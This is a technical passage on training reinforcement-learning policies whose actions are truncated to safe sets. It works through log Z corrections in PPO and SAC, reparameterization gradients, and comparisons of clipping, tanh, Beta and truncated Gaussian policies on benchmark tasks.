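A uniform density over $[0,2]$ and $[3,5]$ can be used to check the formula. Its total length is 4, so its entropy is $\ln4=1.39$. Each part has weight ½ and entropy $\ln2$, so the correct formula gives $\ln2+\ln2=\ln4$, while the printed formula gives $3\ln2=2.08$. The proof handles the weights correctly until it splits the expression into two sums, where it omits them from the second. Stolz and colleagues repeat the formula and proof in the version published at the AAAI conference. Their benchmark results don't depend on the formula, because those tasks used only single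 boxes and polytopes. If a program did use the formula, an entropy bonus would reward randomness inside a box that the policy almost never chooses as strongly as inside one that it chooses all the time.

If the safe set is made up of separate polytopes instead of boxes, the program can still choose a part and then sample within it, but it has to estimate every $Z_i$ first. For other non-convex sets, Stolz and colleagues recommend rejection sampling with a cap of $M$ attempts and, if possible, a fallback action known to be safe, though they note that this introduces a bias. With $M=100$ and $Z=0.01$, the controller would use the fallback in 37% of its decisions. The density formula doesn't include this added probability, so the fallback's log-probability in the update is wrong even though the action is safe.

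## Training a truncated policy with PPO and SAC

Sampling every action from the safe set keeps the cart from hitting the wall during training, even if the policy update is wrong. How well the cart learns to drive depends on the log-probability and the entropy in that update, and both contain $\log Z$. *Excluding the Irrelevant*, by Stolz and colleagues, leaves out $\log Z$ when it has no exact formula.

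The examples below use the same cart as before. Its network outputs a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and its safe accelerations run from −1 to −0.5 m/s². Then $Z=0.136$, and the average executed action is −0.692 m/s². An update is "uncorrected" if the program draws actions from the truncated policy but uses the base policy's log-probability and entropy.

### The first PPO update on a batch

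When PPO starts on a new batch, the ratio $\rho$ equals 1 for every action. If the advantages are exact, omitting $\log Z$ at this point doesn't change the average gradient, because the missing term is the same for every action in a state.

Suppose the cart's advantage rises by 1 for each extra m/s², so that $A=a+0.692$. The expected gradient for the mean is then 0.073 with or without $\log Z$. But the estimate from a single action has a standard deviation of 0.08 with $\log Z$ and 0.41 without it, so the update without $\log Z$ needs about 28 times as many actions for the same accuracy.

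When the advantages are estimated, the average gradient changes too. If the estimates here are all too high by 0.1, the uncorrected gradient becomes $0.073-0.277=-0.204$, so training makes the cart brake harder although gentler braking is better. An error of 0.026 is enough to cancel the gradient, and this is small compared with the advantages' standard deviation of 0.135 in this state. With the correct score, such an error adds noise to the gradient but no bias.

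Most PPO implementations also normalise the advantages. *Gym-μRTS* (Huang, Ontañón and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. This makes the advantages average to zero over a batch but not within each state. If the estimates are 0.1 too high near the wall and 0.1 too low far from it, the errors cancel over the batch, so normalisation doesn't remove them. They don't cancel in the uncorrected gradient, because far from the wall $Z$ is close to one and $\nabla_\theta\log Z$ is close to zero.

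### Later updates on the same batch

After the first update, the old and new policies have different normalising constants, and the correct ratio is

$$\rho=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}\cdot\frac{Z_{\text{old}}(s)}{Z_{\text{new}}(s)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{new}}$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are the base densities. To compute it, the program has to store each state's safe set with the batch and evaluate $Z_{\text{new}}$ again after every change to the weights.

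Suppose an update moves the cart's mean from 0 to −0.1. For the action −0.6, the base density rises by a factor of 1.246 and $Z$ by a factor of 1.294, so the correct ratio is 0.963. If the action has a positive advantage, PPO should now raise the mean again. The uncorrected program instead computes a ratio of 1.246, which exceeds the limit of 1.2 set by a clipping range of 0.2, so it stops learning from the action.

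The same thing happens across almost the whole interval. The correct ratios run from 0.92 at −0.5 to 1.13 at −1, so PPO clips none of them. The uncorrected ratios run from 1.20 to 1.46 and exceed 1.2 for 98% of the old policy's actions. Among these, only actions with a negative advantage still contribute to the gradient, and each raises the mean because the base score is negative for every permitted action. If the first update had instead raised the mean to 0.1, nearly all uncorrected ratios would be below 0.8. Only actions with a positive advantage would then contribute, and each would lower the mean. In this state, clipping the uncorrected ratios therefore moves the mean back towards its old value, regardless of which actions were good.

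A common test for PPO code checks that all ratios equal one before the first update. This check doesn't detect a missing $Z$, because the uncorrected ratio also starts at one. A better test averages the ratio over many actions the old policy drew in one state. The correct ratio has an expected value of one after any update, while the uncorrected ratio averages $Z_{\text{new}}/Z_{\text{old}}$, or 1.294 here.

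The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved, can also reveal the error. Programs often estimate it as the average of $\log\pi_{\text{old}}-\log\pi_{\text{new}}$ over the batch. For the cart, the true value is 0.0015, but the estimate without $Z$ is −0.257, even though a KL divergence can't be negative. Another common estimator, the average of $\rho-1-\log\rho$, is never negative, but without $Z$ it gives 0.038, about 26 times the true value. The same error could have inflated the exploding KL divergence that Huang and Ontañón reported for naive masking, if they computed it from the unmasked probabilities.

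### The entropy bonus

PPO programs usually add the policy's entropy to the objective, multiplied by a small coefficient. Huang and colleagues use 0.01. The base entropy is a poor guide to how random the executed actions are:

| Standard deviation | Base entropy | Truncated entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.726 | −0.777 |
| 1 | 1.419 | −0.699 |
| 5 | 3.028 | −0.693 |
| 50 | 5.331 | −0.693 |

The base policy's entropy grows without limit as $\sigma$ increases, and its derivative with respect to $\log\sigma$ is always 1. The truncated policy's entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the interval's length, $\log0.5=-0.693$, and its derivative falls from 0.31 at $\sigma=0.5$ to 0.02 at $\sigma=1$.

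An uncorrected entropy bonus continues to widen the Gaussian even after the executed actions are nearly uniform. Without truncation, a very wide Gaussian would produce extreme actions and lose reward, which would counteract the bonus. Truncation removes those actions, so the loss of reward is bounded. A wide Gaussian also slows learning, because the score for the mean contains a factor of $1/\sigma^2$. At $\sigma=5$, the score of the action −0.5 is 0.010, compared with 0.766 at $\sigma=0.5$.

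Unlike the untruncated entropy, the truncated entropy depends on the mean. Its derivative with respect to the cart's mean is −0.21, so a correct entropy bonus moves the mean back towards the safe interval, which makes the truncated density flatter.

*Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared entropy bonuses in PPO by training a simulated leg with 80 muscles to walk. The policy used a smooth function instead of truncation to bring each Gaussian draw into the permitted range. With a bonus for the entropy of the original Gaussian, at a coefficient of only 0.001, 71% of the muscle commands ended up within 5% of a limit. The share was 30% without a bonus and 19% with a bonus for the entropy of the executed commands. Each figure is an average over three training runs. The averages followed the same order in a second task, in which a simulated dog had to stand.

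It is reasonable to leave out the entropy bonus when the correct entropy is hard to compute. Even then, the PPO ratio for a truncated policy must include the normalizing constant $Z$, which depends on the network's weights, so it doesn't cancel between the old and new policies. In the work of He and colleagues, the ratio could stay unchanged because their smooth function doesn't depend on the weights and its contribution to the density cancels.

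### Log Z in SAC

SAC uses the log-probability of a sampled action in two places. The first is the target for the critic, which estimates the value of an action together with the entropy of later steps:

$$y=r+\gamma\big(Q(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi^{\text{safe}}(a'\mid s')\big).$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is an action sampled from the current policy at $s'$. Sampling $a'$ requires the safe set of $s'$, so the program must store that set in the replay buffer or recompute it.

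Replacing the truncated log-probability with the base one adds $-\gamma\alpha\log Z(s')$ to the target. Because $Z$ is below one, this term is a bonus, and it is largest in states where the base policy gives the permitted actions little probability, which are often close to danger. For the cart, $-\log Z$ is 2.0, which gives a bonus of about 0.3 per step at $\alpha=0.15$. If the mean moves up to 1, $-\log Z$ rises to 6.6 and the bonus to about 1. In a task with a penalty of one point per step, the bonus would then cancel almost all of the penalty for staying near the wall.

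*FastDSAC* (2026), a variant of SAC for humanoid robots, bounds the actions in the critic's target with a smooth mapping instead of truncating them. It also computes their log-probability under the resulting distribution, so that the entropy term matches the bounded actions.

The second place is the update of the policy, which minimises the average of $\alpha\log\pi^{\text{safe}}(a\mid s)-Q(s,a)$. Writing $a$ as a differentiable function of $\theta$ and independent noise gives the gradient

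$$\mathbb E\Big[\alpha\nabla_\theta\log\pi^{\text{safe}}_\theta(a\mid s)+\big(\alpha\nabla_a\log\pi^{\text{safe}}_\theta(a\mid s)-\nabla_aQ(s,a)\big)\nabla_\theta a\Big].$$

Stolz and colleagues' paper on truncated distributions omits the $\alpha$ from the first term of this formula. The mistake is harmless if the program differentiates the objective automatically. The first term contains the score, so it averages to zero when $Z$ is included and to $\alpha\nabla_\theta\log Z$ when $Z is omitted. For the cart, omitting $Z$ gives an average of $-2.77\alpha$, so minimising the objective raises the mean, moving it away from the safe interval.

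As the mean rises from 0 to 1, the truncated entropy falls from −0.78 to −1.07 because the actions concentrate near the upper limit. The uncorrected substitute, the average of $-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ over the executed actions, rises from 1.22 to 5.57 because those actions become less likely under the base policy. Uncorrected SAC counts this as extra randomness.

### Differentiating through the sampled action

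The last factor in SAC's gradient, $\nabla_\theta a$, describes how the sampled action moves when the weights change. For an interval, the inverse-CDF formula from the earlier section determines this movement, and the program can find it without differentiating an inverse function. Figurnov, Mohamed and Mnih (2018), in *Implicit Reparameterization Gradients*, start from the cumulative probability $F_\theta(a)$ of the sampled action. If the random number $y=F_\theta(a)$ stays fixed while $\theta$ changes, the total derivative of $F_\theta(a)$ must be zero:

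$$\frac{\partial F_\theta(a)}{\partial\theta}+\pi^{\text{safe}}_\theta(a\mid s)\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial\theta}=0
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\frac{\partial a}{\partial\theta}=-\frac{\partial F_\theta(a)/\partial\theta}{\pi^{\text{safe}}_\theta(a\mid s)}.$$

For a truncated Gaussian, $F_\theta(a)=\big(\Phi(\xi)-\Phi(l')\big)/Z$ with $\xi=(a-\mu)/\sigma$. All three of $\xi$, $l'$ and $u'$ fall by $1/\sigma$ per unit of $\mu$, so

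$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial\mu}=\frac{\varphi(l')-\varphi(\xi)+y\,\big(\varphi(u')-\varphi(l')\big)}{\sigma Z}.$$

Dividing by the density $\varphi(\xi)/(\sigma Z)$ and changing the sign gives the derivative with respect to the mean that the earlier section stated. The same steps for the standard deviation give

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial\sigma}=\xi-\frac{(1-y)\,l'\varphi(l')+y\,u'\varphi(u')}{\varphi(\xi)}.$$

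At $y=0.5$, the cart's action is −0.668, and the two derivatives are 0.094 and −0.27. An ordinary Gaussian with the same $\xi$ would have derivatives of 1 and −1.34. The truncated policy's derivatives are both zero at the limits of the interval, so a small change in the network never moves an action out of the safe set.

This method works with any sampler, including rejection sampling, because the program can compute $y$ from the sampled action. For a box, the method treats each component separately.

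### Fixed noise in a moving set

For polytopes, Stolz and colleagues propose a different way to write the action. Their Proposition 3 sets $a=\mu+L\varepsilon$, where $LL^\top$ is the covariance matrix of the base policy. The noise $\varepsilon$ follows a standard Gaussian truncated to the set

$$\tilde{\mathcal A}=\{L^{-1}(a-\mu):a\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)\}.$$

The proof shows that the resulting actions have the right distribution, but it doesn't cover the gradient. The gradient requires noise whose distribution doesn't depend on the parameters, and that condition fails here because the set $\tilde{\mathcal A}$ moves whenever $\mu$ or $L$ changes.

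For the cart, $\varepsilon$ lies between −2 and −1 when the mean is 0, and between −1.8 and −0.8 when the mean is −0.1. A program that treats $\varepsilon$ as fixed obtains $\partial a/\partial\mu=1$ for every action, but at a mean of 0 the average executed action moves by only 0.073 per unit of $\mu$. The program's derivative is about 14 times too large, and the error grows as the mean moves farther from the safe set. At a mean of 5, the correct average derivative is 0.008, but the program still obtains 1. For an action at the upper limit, treating $\varepsilon$ as fixed implies that a higher mean would push the action out of the safe set.

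The paper makes the same mistake for rejection sampling, which it describes as differentiable if the program writes each proposal as $\mu+L\varepsilon$. The derivative of that expression omits the effect of the mean on which proposals the sampler accepts.

Whether the wrong derivative ruins training depends on $\log Z$. If the log-probability includes it, the score averages to zero, and the fixed-noise gradient for the mean reduces to

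$$\mathbb E\big[\alpha\,\partial_a\log\pi^{\text{safe}}(a\mid s)-\partial_aQ(s,a)\big].$$

The correct gradient averages the same expression but first multiplies it by $\partial a/\partial\mu$ for each action. The two gradients are often zero at similar means. For example, if the critic's value rises by 1 per m/s², with $\alpha=0.15$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the correct gradient is zero at a mean of about 0.98 and the fixed-noise gradient at about 1.04.

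If the program also leaves out $\log Z$, the base log-probability of $\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$ doesn't depend on $\mu$, so the gradient for the mean is just $-\mathbb E[\partial_aQ]$. No entropy term slows the mean, and it keeps moving outwards at the same rate as long as the critic's value rises towards the limit.

Even with $\log Z$, fixed noise distorts learning when a network serves many states. A cart near the wall influences the weights as much as a cart with a full range of actions, although the network has far less control over what the first cart does. In several dimensions, the gradient can also point in the wrong direction. Suppose the critic's gradient is $(1,-0.9)$ for the drone whose two thrusts must stay within 0.1 of each other. Nearly all of that gradient points across the narrow strip of safe actions, where the drone has little room to move. Only the component along the strip,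 $(0.05,0.05)$, is useful. Fixed noise passes on the whole vector, which pushes the mean sideways out of the strip.

### Correct gradients for polytopes

Part of the missing correction appears in work on rejection samplers. Naesseth, Ruiz and colleagues (2016), in *Reparameterization Gradients through Acceptance-Rejection Sampling Algorithms*, point out that the accepted sample is in general a discontinuous function of the parameters, so differentiating straight through the sampler may give the wrong answer. They add a term for the change in the distribution of the accepted noise. It is enough for the gamma and Dirichlet distributions they study, but a hard limit needs another term, because the edge of the accepted region also moves. For a function $f$ of the cart's action, the full derivative is

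$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\mu}\mathbb E[f(a)]=\mathbb E[f'(a)]-\mathbb E[f(a)]\,\frac{\partial\log Z}{\partial\mu}+\frac{f(l)\varphi(l')-f(u)\varphi(u')}{\sigma Z}.$$

With $f(a)=a$, the three terms are 1, −1.913 and 0.986, which add up to the correct 0.073. The first two alone sum to −0.913, so applying the formula of Naesseth and colleagues without the boundary term would give the wrong sign.

*Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models* (Lee, Yu and Yang, 2018) derives the boundary term for regions in any number of dimensions and proves with an example that the ordinary pathwise gradient is wrong without it. It also gives an unbiased estimator for flat boundaries, which suits polytopes. For each face, the program draws all but one of the noise components and solves the face's equation for the last. It counts the resulting point only if the point also satisfies the other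 inequalities. SAC would then need the critic's value at these boundary points and an estimate of $Z$, so the method needs a lot of computation when there are many faces.

Figurnov and colleagues extend their method to several dimensions using conditional cumulative probabilities, first of $a_1$, then of $a_2$ given $a_1$, and so on. For the triangle from the previous section, the first of these requires a one-dimensional integral. In six dimensions, it requires a five-dimensional integral over the remaining components, which presents the same difficulty as computing $Z$.

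Differentiating through the hit-and-run sampler is simpler than using Proposition 3, which Stolz and colleagues introduced because they considered the sampler non-differentiable. Each hit-and-run step draws from a Gaussian truncated to a chord. If the program computes this draw with the inverse-CDF formula and holds the random direction and the number $y$ fixed, the new point changes continuously with the parameters.

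In the example from the previous section, the walk starts at $(-0.5,-0.5)$ with direction $(0.6,0.8)$ and $y=0.5$. Raising the first component of the base mean by 0.1 raises the Gaussian's mean along the chord by 0.06. The derivative of the step length with respect to the mean along the chord is 0.187, so the step becomes 0.0112 longer and the new point moves by $(0.0067,0.0090)$. Automatic differentiation can propagate this change through all later steps, including its effect on the ends of the next chords. This gives the exact pathwise gradient for a walk of that length, but not for the truncated policy if the walk stops before it has converged. Memory use grows with the number of steps.

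*Slice Sampling Reparameterization Gradients*, by Zoltowski, Cai and Adams, differentiates a similar random walk. Its sampler also moves along random directions and was developed for distributions whose normalising constant is hard to compute. Walks that accept or reject each move are harder to differentiate, because a small change in the parameters can change whether a move is accepted. *Gradient Estimation via Differentiable Metropolis-Hastings* (2024) provides a gradient estimator that accounts for these changes.

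SAC can also update its policy with the score, as PPO does, which avoids differentiating the sampler. The gradient of the expected value is the average of $\big(Q(s,a)-b(s)\big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi^{\text{safe}}_\theta(a\mid s)$, where $b(s)$ is an estimate of the average value in the state. This works for any safe set if $\nabla_\theta\log Z$ can be estimated, for instance from samples, but it is noisier than a pathwise gradient. For the cart with a linear critic and the exact average as $b$, the single-action gradient estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.08 with the score and 0.04 with the pathwise gradient.

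### Training results with and without the correction

In their paper on truncated distributions, Stolz and colleagues benchmark six versions of truncation. Two use box-shaped safe sets, one with the exact formulas and one uncorrected. The other four use polytopes and take $Z$ and the entropy from the outer box, the inner box, the combined estimate, or the untruncated base policy. Each version was trained with PPO and SAC on three tasks, ten times per combination.

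In Seeker-2D and Seeker-3D, an agent has to reach a goal among several obstacles in two or three dimensions. It receives 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 100 for a collision. At every other step, it receives the distance it has gained towards the goal, minus one. In Quadrotor, a 2D drone has to hold a target state despite disturbances and receives a reward between −1 and 0 per step. According to the plot axes in Stolz and colleagues' paper, PPO trained for about 300,000 steps on Seeker-2D and Quadrotor and 800,000 on Seeker-3D, and SAC trained for less than half as many.

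The paper presents the returns as curves with 95% confidence intervals and describes them in words, without a table of final values. Its descriptions amount to the following:

| Task and algorithm | Best corrected versions | Uncorrected, box | Uncorrected, polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker-2D, PPO and SAC | Outer box | Struggles to learn | Struggles to learn |
| Seeker-3D, PPO and SAC | Outer box, well ahead of inner and combined | Fails | Fails |
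| Quadrotor, PPO | Exact formulas | Fails after early progress | Slightly better than the three approximations |
| Quadrotor, SAC | Exact formulas and inner box | Does not learn | Learns at first, then stalls |

The box-shaped sets give the cleanest comparison because the exact and uncorrected versions permit the same actions and differ only in the update. The exact version achieved high returns on Seeker-2D and was among the best on Quadrotor, while the uncorrected one failed on all three tasks. This is strong evidence for including $\log Z$, but it doesn't show whether $\log Z$ matters more in the log-probability or in the entropy, since the uncorrected versions omit it from both.

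On Seeker-3D, the uncorrected versions of PPO failed even though the program went through each batch only once, so repeated passes can't be the only cause. A single pass still contains several updates, because the program splits each batch into smaller ones. On Seeker-2D, the entropy coefficient was 0.0013, so the entropy bonus is unlikely to be the main cause there. Stolz and colleagues tuned all settings for the algorithms without truncation and reused them for the truncated versions, so separate tuning might have changed the size of the differences.

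The SAC results on Quadrotor are consistent with the gradients derived above. The uncorrected entropy term pushes the mean out of the safe set when boxes are used with the exact pathwise gradient, and that version never learned. With polytopes and fixed noise, the term has no effect on the mean, and training made some progress before it stalled. No experiment has isolated the entropy term's effect on training.

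It is harder to explain why the uncorrected polytope version succeeded with PPO on Quadrotor. Omitting $Z$ should do the most harm under this task's settings, which were five passes per batch, a clipping range of 0.10 and the largest entropy coefficient, 0.022. The uncorrected box version failed with the same settings. The corrections may have been poor, because the drone's safe sets can be narrow, slanted strips, which boxes approximate badly. For example, if the mean lies in the middle of a strip but far from the inner box, the correct term is close to zero, but the inner box gives a large one. With estimated advantages and repeated passes, such a correction can do more harm than omitting it. The lead was slight, so it may also be due to chance.

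The outer box gave the least accurate $Z$ in the numerical tests in more than two dimensions, yet it performed best on both Seeker tasks. Stolz and colleagues suggest that calculating $Z$ is unstable when the safe set is small, and that overestimating $Z$ protects against this. Another possibility is that the numerical tests kept the Gaussian's mean near the polytope, while training pushes it outwards.

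For the triangle with a mean of $(3,-3)$ and a standard deviation of 0.5, the correct average of the first component is 0.83. The outer box gives 0.89 and the inner box gives −0.08. Dividing the differences by $\sigma^2$ gives the error in the score, which is −0.2 for the outer box and 3.6 for the inner box. This would explain why the outer box beat the inner box, but not why it beat the combined estimate, because the outer box contributes almost all of the combined $Z$ in this state and so has nearly the same gradient as the combined estimate.

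Numerical failure could explain why the combined estimate did poorly in PPO, because the entropy formula contains the logarithm of the inner box's $Z$, and an infinite value there would spoil the weighted average. It less easily explains why the outer box also did best in SAC, which usually takes its entropy from the log-probability, where the outer box's contribution keeps the combined $Z$ above zero. Until someone tests these explanations, a good result with the outer box on one task is weak evidence that it will work on another.

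## Truncation, clipping or squashing for actuator limits

When the cart is far from the wall, its safe action set is the whole range of its motor, from −1 to 1 m/s². With several motors, the set is a box. Besides truncating the policy, a program can keep actions inside the box by clipping each out-of-range action to the nearest limit, squashing all actions with a smooth function, or using a distribution that is bounded from the start. All four methods enforce the limits at every step, but they differ in how often the controller acts at the limits and in how well it learns.

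### Clipping and its gradient

With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, 16% of the cart's draws exceed 1 m/s², and clipping sets them to exactly 1 m/s². Clipping leaves the density between the limits unchanged, so there is no normalising constant. It also works when the limits depend on the state. In the earlier braking example, with a mean of 0 and a safe interval from −1 to −0.5, clipping would execute exactly −0.5 in 84% of decisions.

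PPO programs usually compute the score from the draw before clipping. This is valid because the program can treat the clipping as part of the motor, but it adds noise. Draws of 1.1 and 2 have the same effect on the cart, yet their scores for the mean are 2.4 and 6. Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, remove this noise by replacing the log-probability of a draw $a$ with

$$\begin{cases}\log\Phi(l') & \text{if } a\le l,\\ \log\pi_\theta(a\mid s) & \text{if } l<a<u,\\ \log\big(1-\Phi(u')\big) & \text{if } a\ge u.\end{cases}$$

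Every draw above the limit now has a score of 3.05, the average of the base scores in that region. Since all these draws lead to the same action and the same expected return, using their average score leaves the expected gradient unchanged and lowers the variance of the gradient estimate. The reduction is largest when the mean is outside the limits. At a mean of 2, the base scores above the limit have an average of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 1.9.

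Eisenach, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Marginal Policy Gradients*, extend the proof to policies with correlated components. They also warn against a different shortcut, clipping the action first and then using the base density at the clipped value. For the cart, this gives every draw above the limit a score of 2 instead of 3.05, which biases the gradient.

Whether clipped Gaussian policies have biased gradients, as is commonly claimed, depends on this distinction. *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2021) derives the bias from the difference in value between an out-of-range action and an action at the limit. If the motor clips the action, the two values are equal, so the bias is zero unless a critic assigns them different values or the program takes the shortcut above.

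Fujita and Maeda tested their gradient with PPO and its predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), on ten tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They trained each combination 50 times for a million steps and compared average return over the whole of training. According to their results table, their gradient was significantly better on seven tasks with PPO and on four with TRPO, and significantly worse on none. In the text, however, they report three for PPO and seven for TRPO. In runs of ten million steps, their gradient raised PPO's average on the Humanoid walking task from 3,107 to 3,650.

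### Boundary action bias

Even with an unbiased gradient, clipping can lead a policy to overuse the limits. Lee and colleagues call this boundary action bias and attribute it to a feedback loop. A clipped Gaussian policy often executes actions at the limits, so these actions make up much of the training data. Unless they are clearly bad, training makes them more likely and moves the mean outwards. The usual score also counts draws at different distances beyond a limit as different actions, although the motor does the same thing for each.

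On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task with action limits of ±1, the mean of a trained PPO policy reached 3 to 5 in absolute value. At a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, only about one draw in 32,000 falls between the limits, so the policy has almost no chance to learn that a gentler action is better. Widening the Gaussian helps only a little, because at this mean no standard deviation puts more than 16% of draws within them.

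Lee and colleagues measured the share of actions with an absolute value above 0.99. With clipped Gaussians, the share was roughly 10–30% on five of eight MuJoCo tasks, and Fujita and Maeda's gradient didn't lower it much. With bounded distributions, it was 0–2%. On the two tasks with a robot arm, which require precise movements, the share fell to almost zero even with clipping.

One experiment tested whether frequent limit actions cause poor returns by increasing the share of such actions, either with an entropy bonus or by restricting the policy to the limits alone. Returns mostly fell, but on Hopper and Swimmer the effect was weaker or reversed. Both changes affect more than the share of limit actions, so the results support the idea that these actions lower returns but don't isolate them as the cause.

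### Tanh squashing and the Beta distribution

The usual bounded policy in SAC draws $z$ from a Gaussian and executes $a=\tanh(z)$, which always lies between −1 and 1. The function compresses large values of $z$ into a narrow band near the limits, so the density there has to rise by the inverse of the function's slope:

$$\log\pi(a\mid s)=\log\mathcal N(z;\mu,\sigma^2)-\log\big(1-\tanh^2 z\big).$$

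With several motors, the program sums this over the components. For an interval from $l$ to $u$, it rescales the action and also subtracts $\log\frac{u-l}{2}$. The formula fails numerically for large $z$. At $z=10$, $\tanh(z)$ rounds to 1 in single precision and the last logarithm becomes infinite. *FastDSAC* computes that logarithm in the equivalent form $2\big(\log2-z-\log(1+e^{-2z})\big)$, which gives the correct value, −18.6.

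Squashing changes the shape of the distribution more than truncation does. If the Gaussian has a mean of zero, the squashed density has two peaks once $\sigma$ exceeds 0.71, and at $\sigma=1$ they are at about ±0.96. *Exciting Action* (2024), which trained a simulated humanoid with muscles, suggests that such a distribution may suit the way muscles activate. It is a poor starting point for a motor that needs gentle commands. *Beyond Distributions* (2025) lists vanishing gradients as a known problem with squashing. The slope of tanh is $1-a^2$, so at $a=0.99$ only 2% of the critic's gradient reaches $z$.

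Papers sometimes use "truncated" to mean squashed. *FastDSAC* uses a "truncated Gaussian" only in the critic's target, where it computes $\mu+c\tanh(z-\mu)$. This mapping moves every sample to within $c$ of the mean, so the correction to the log-probability is the logarithm of the mapping's slope, not $\log Z$. The mapping also doesn't enforce the motor's limits. With a mean of 0.9 and $c=0.5$, it can produce an action of almost 1.4.

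Chou, Maturana and Scherer (2017), in *Improving Stochastic Policy Gradients in Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the Gaussian with a Beta distribution. It is defined for $x$ between 0 and 1, and the program stretches $x$ to the motor's range. With shape parameters $p$ and $q$, its density is

$$\frac{\Gamma(p+q)}{\Gamma(p)\,\Gamma(q)}\,x^{p-1}(1-x)^{q-1},$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to real numbers. Two papers misprint the numerator, Petrazzini and Antonelo as $\Gamma(pq)$ and *Exciting Action* as $\Gamma(p-q)$. For $p=2$ and $q=3$, the correct factor is 12, while the misprints give 60 and an undefined value. A program that copied either formula would compute wrong gradients, because the network outputs $p$ and $q$.

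Petrazzini and Antonelo keep both Beta parameters above 1 by adding 1 to a positive network output, so the density has a single peak and falls to zero at both limits. A Beta sample can't be written as a simple function of Gaussian noise, so *Soft Actor-Critic with Beta Policy via Implicit Reparameterization Gradients* (2024) trains SAC with implicit gradients, which also work for a truncated Gaussian.

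Chou and colleagues report that Beta policies learn faster and score higher than Gaussian policies. In Petrazzini and Antonelo's tests with PPO on a simulated moon landing, Beta policies averaged 274 points when sampling their actions, compared with 219 for clipped Gaussian policies. Each average comes from only five training runs, and the Beta policy did much worse in the larger comparison by Lee and colleagues.

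### A truncated Gaussian that can reach the limit

Lee and colleagues truncate the Gaussian to the motor's range and keep its mean inside that range. If $g(s)$ is the network's raw output, the mean is

$$\mu=l+\frac{u-l}{2}\big(\tanh g(s)+1\big).$$

This prevents the numerical failures that occur when the mean is far outside the interval, but it makes the limit hard to reach. Suppose full acceleration is best for the cart. Even with the mean at its highest possible value of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the average action is only 0.60, and 1.6% of actions exceed 0.99. A clipped Gaussian with the same parameters averages 0.80 and exceeds 0.99 in 51% of draws. Lee and colleagues call the truncated policy's tendency toward interior actions a counter-bias. A smaller standard deviation would reduce it, but in their PPO setup all states share one standard deviation, so lowering it for one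 state reduces exploration in every state.

Their solution is to narrow the distribution only when the mean is near a limit. They multiply $\sigma$ by

$$d(\mu)=(1-d_{\min})\Big(1-\Big|\frac{2\mu-u-l}{u-l}\Big|^k\Big)^{1/k}+d_{\min}.$$

(The paper's formula has a 1 in place of one $l$, which for limits of ±1 would put the centre of the curve at the upper limit.) With the paper's settings of $k=2$ and $d_{\min}=0.01$, the factor is 1 in the middle of the range, 0.80 at a mean of 0.6, 0.44 at 0.9 and 0.01 at the limit. At a mean of 1, the cart's standard deviation shrinks from 0.5 to 0.005, and 95% of its actions exceed 0.99. The gradient for the mean now has to include the effect of the mean on the standard deviation, which automatic differentiation handles.

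They compared six policies on the eight MuJoCo tasks, training each with PPO ten times from an initial standard deviation of 0.5. In the table, "corrected gradient" is a clipped Gaussian with Fujita and Maeda's gradient.

| Task | Clipped | Corrected gradient | Beta | Tanh | Truncated | Scale-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5165 | 5399 | 4749 | 5175 | 5216 | **5554** |
| Walker2d | 3153 | 2871 | 2622 | 3559 | 2746 | **3619** |
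| Ant | 4001 | 4124 | 3393 | 4099 | **4164** | 3972 |
| Hopper | 1705 | 1723 | 1448 | 1365 | **1825** | 1488 |
| Humanoid | 3059 | 3045 | **4102** | 2434 | 2074 | 3599 |
| Swimmer | 77.2 | **81.3** | 71.0 | 62.9 | 59.7 | 72.5 |
| Pusher | **−38.2** | −42.3 | −48.2 | −42.3 | −40.9 | −41.1 |
| Reacher | −6.04 | −5.28 | −5.03 | −5.63 | **−4.75** | −4.88 |
| Normalised score | 0.609 | 0.679 | 0.311 | 0.451 | 0.554 | **0.747** |

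The scale-adjusted policy has the best normalised score but the highest return on only two tasks. (The text also reports that it did best on Reacher, which contradicts the table.) The normalised score sets the worst policy on each task to 0 and the best to 1, so a small difference in returns can count as much as a large one. The plain truncated policy had the highest return on three tasks but scored below ordinary clipping overall, so avoiding the limits isn't an advantage in itself.

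With a wider initial standard deviation of 1, the score for clipping fell to 0.373, compared with 0.435 for plain truncation, 0.549 for tanh, 0.604 for the corrected gradient and 0.812 for the scale-adjusted policy. This comparison left out the Beta policy because a Beta distribution with a single peak can't be that wide.

The scale-adjusted policy also did best on four tasks with 38 or 61 action components, where clipping Gaussian policies put nearly half of the actions at the limits. On two of these tasks, plain truncation did worse than clipping. The best $k$ depended on the task. Small values, which narrow the distribution over more of the range, worked better on Swimmer, where large movements help, while large values worked better on Ant. These tests all used fixed limits, but the counter-bias probably also matters when the cart is close to a wall, where the best action is often the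 limit itself.

### Limits on how fast a command may change

A motor may also limit how much its command can change from one step to the next. If the previous command was $a_{t-1}$ and the largest allowed change is $\delta$, the permitted interval is

$$l=\max(a_{\min},\,a_{t-1}-\delta),\qquad u=\min(a_{\max},\,a_{t-1}+\delta).$$

Suppose the cart's acceleration can change by at most 0.5 m/s² per step. After a command of 0.8, the next one must be between 0.3 and 1. The policy and the safe-set calculation both need to include the previous command in the state. From 0.8, the cart needs four steps to reach full braking, so an invariant set that assumes immediate full braking is no longer valid.

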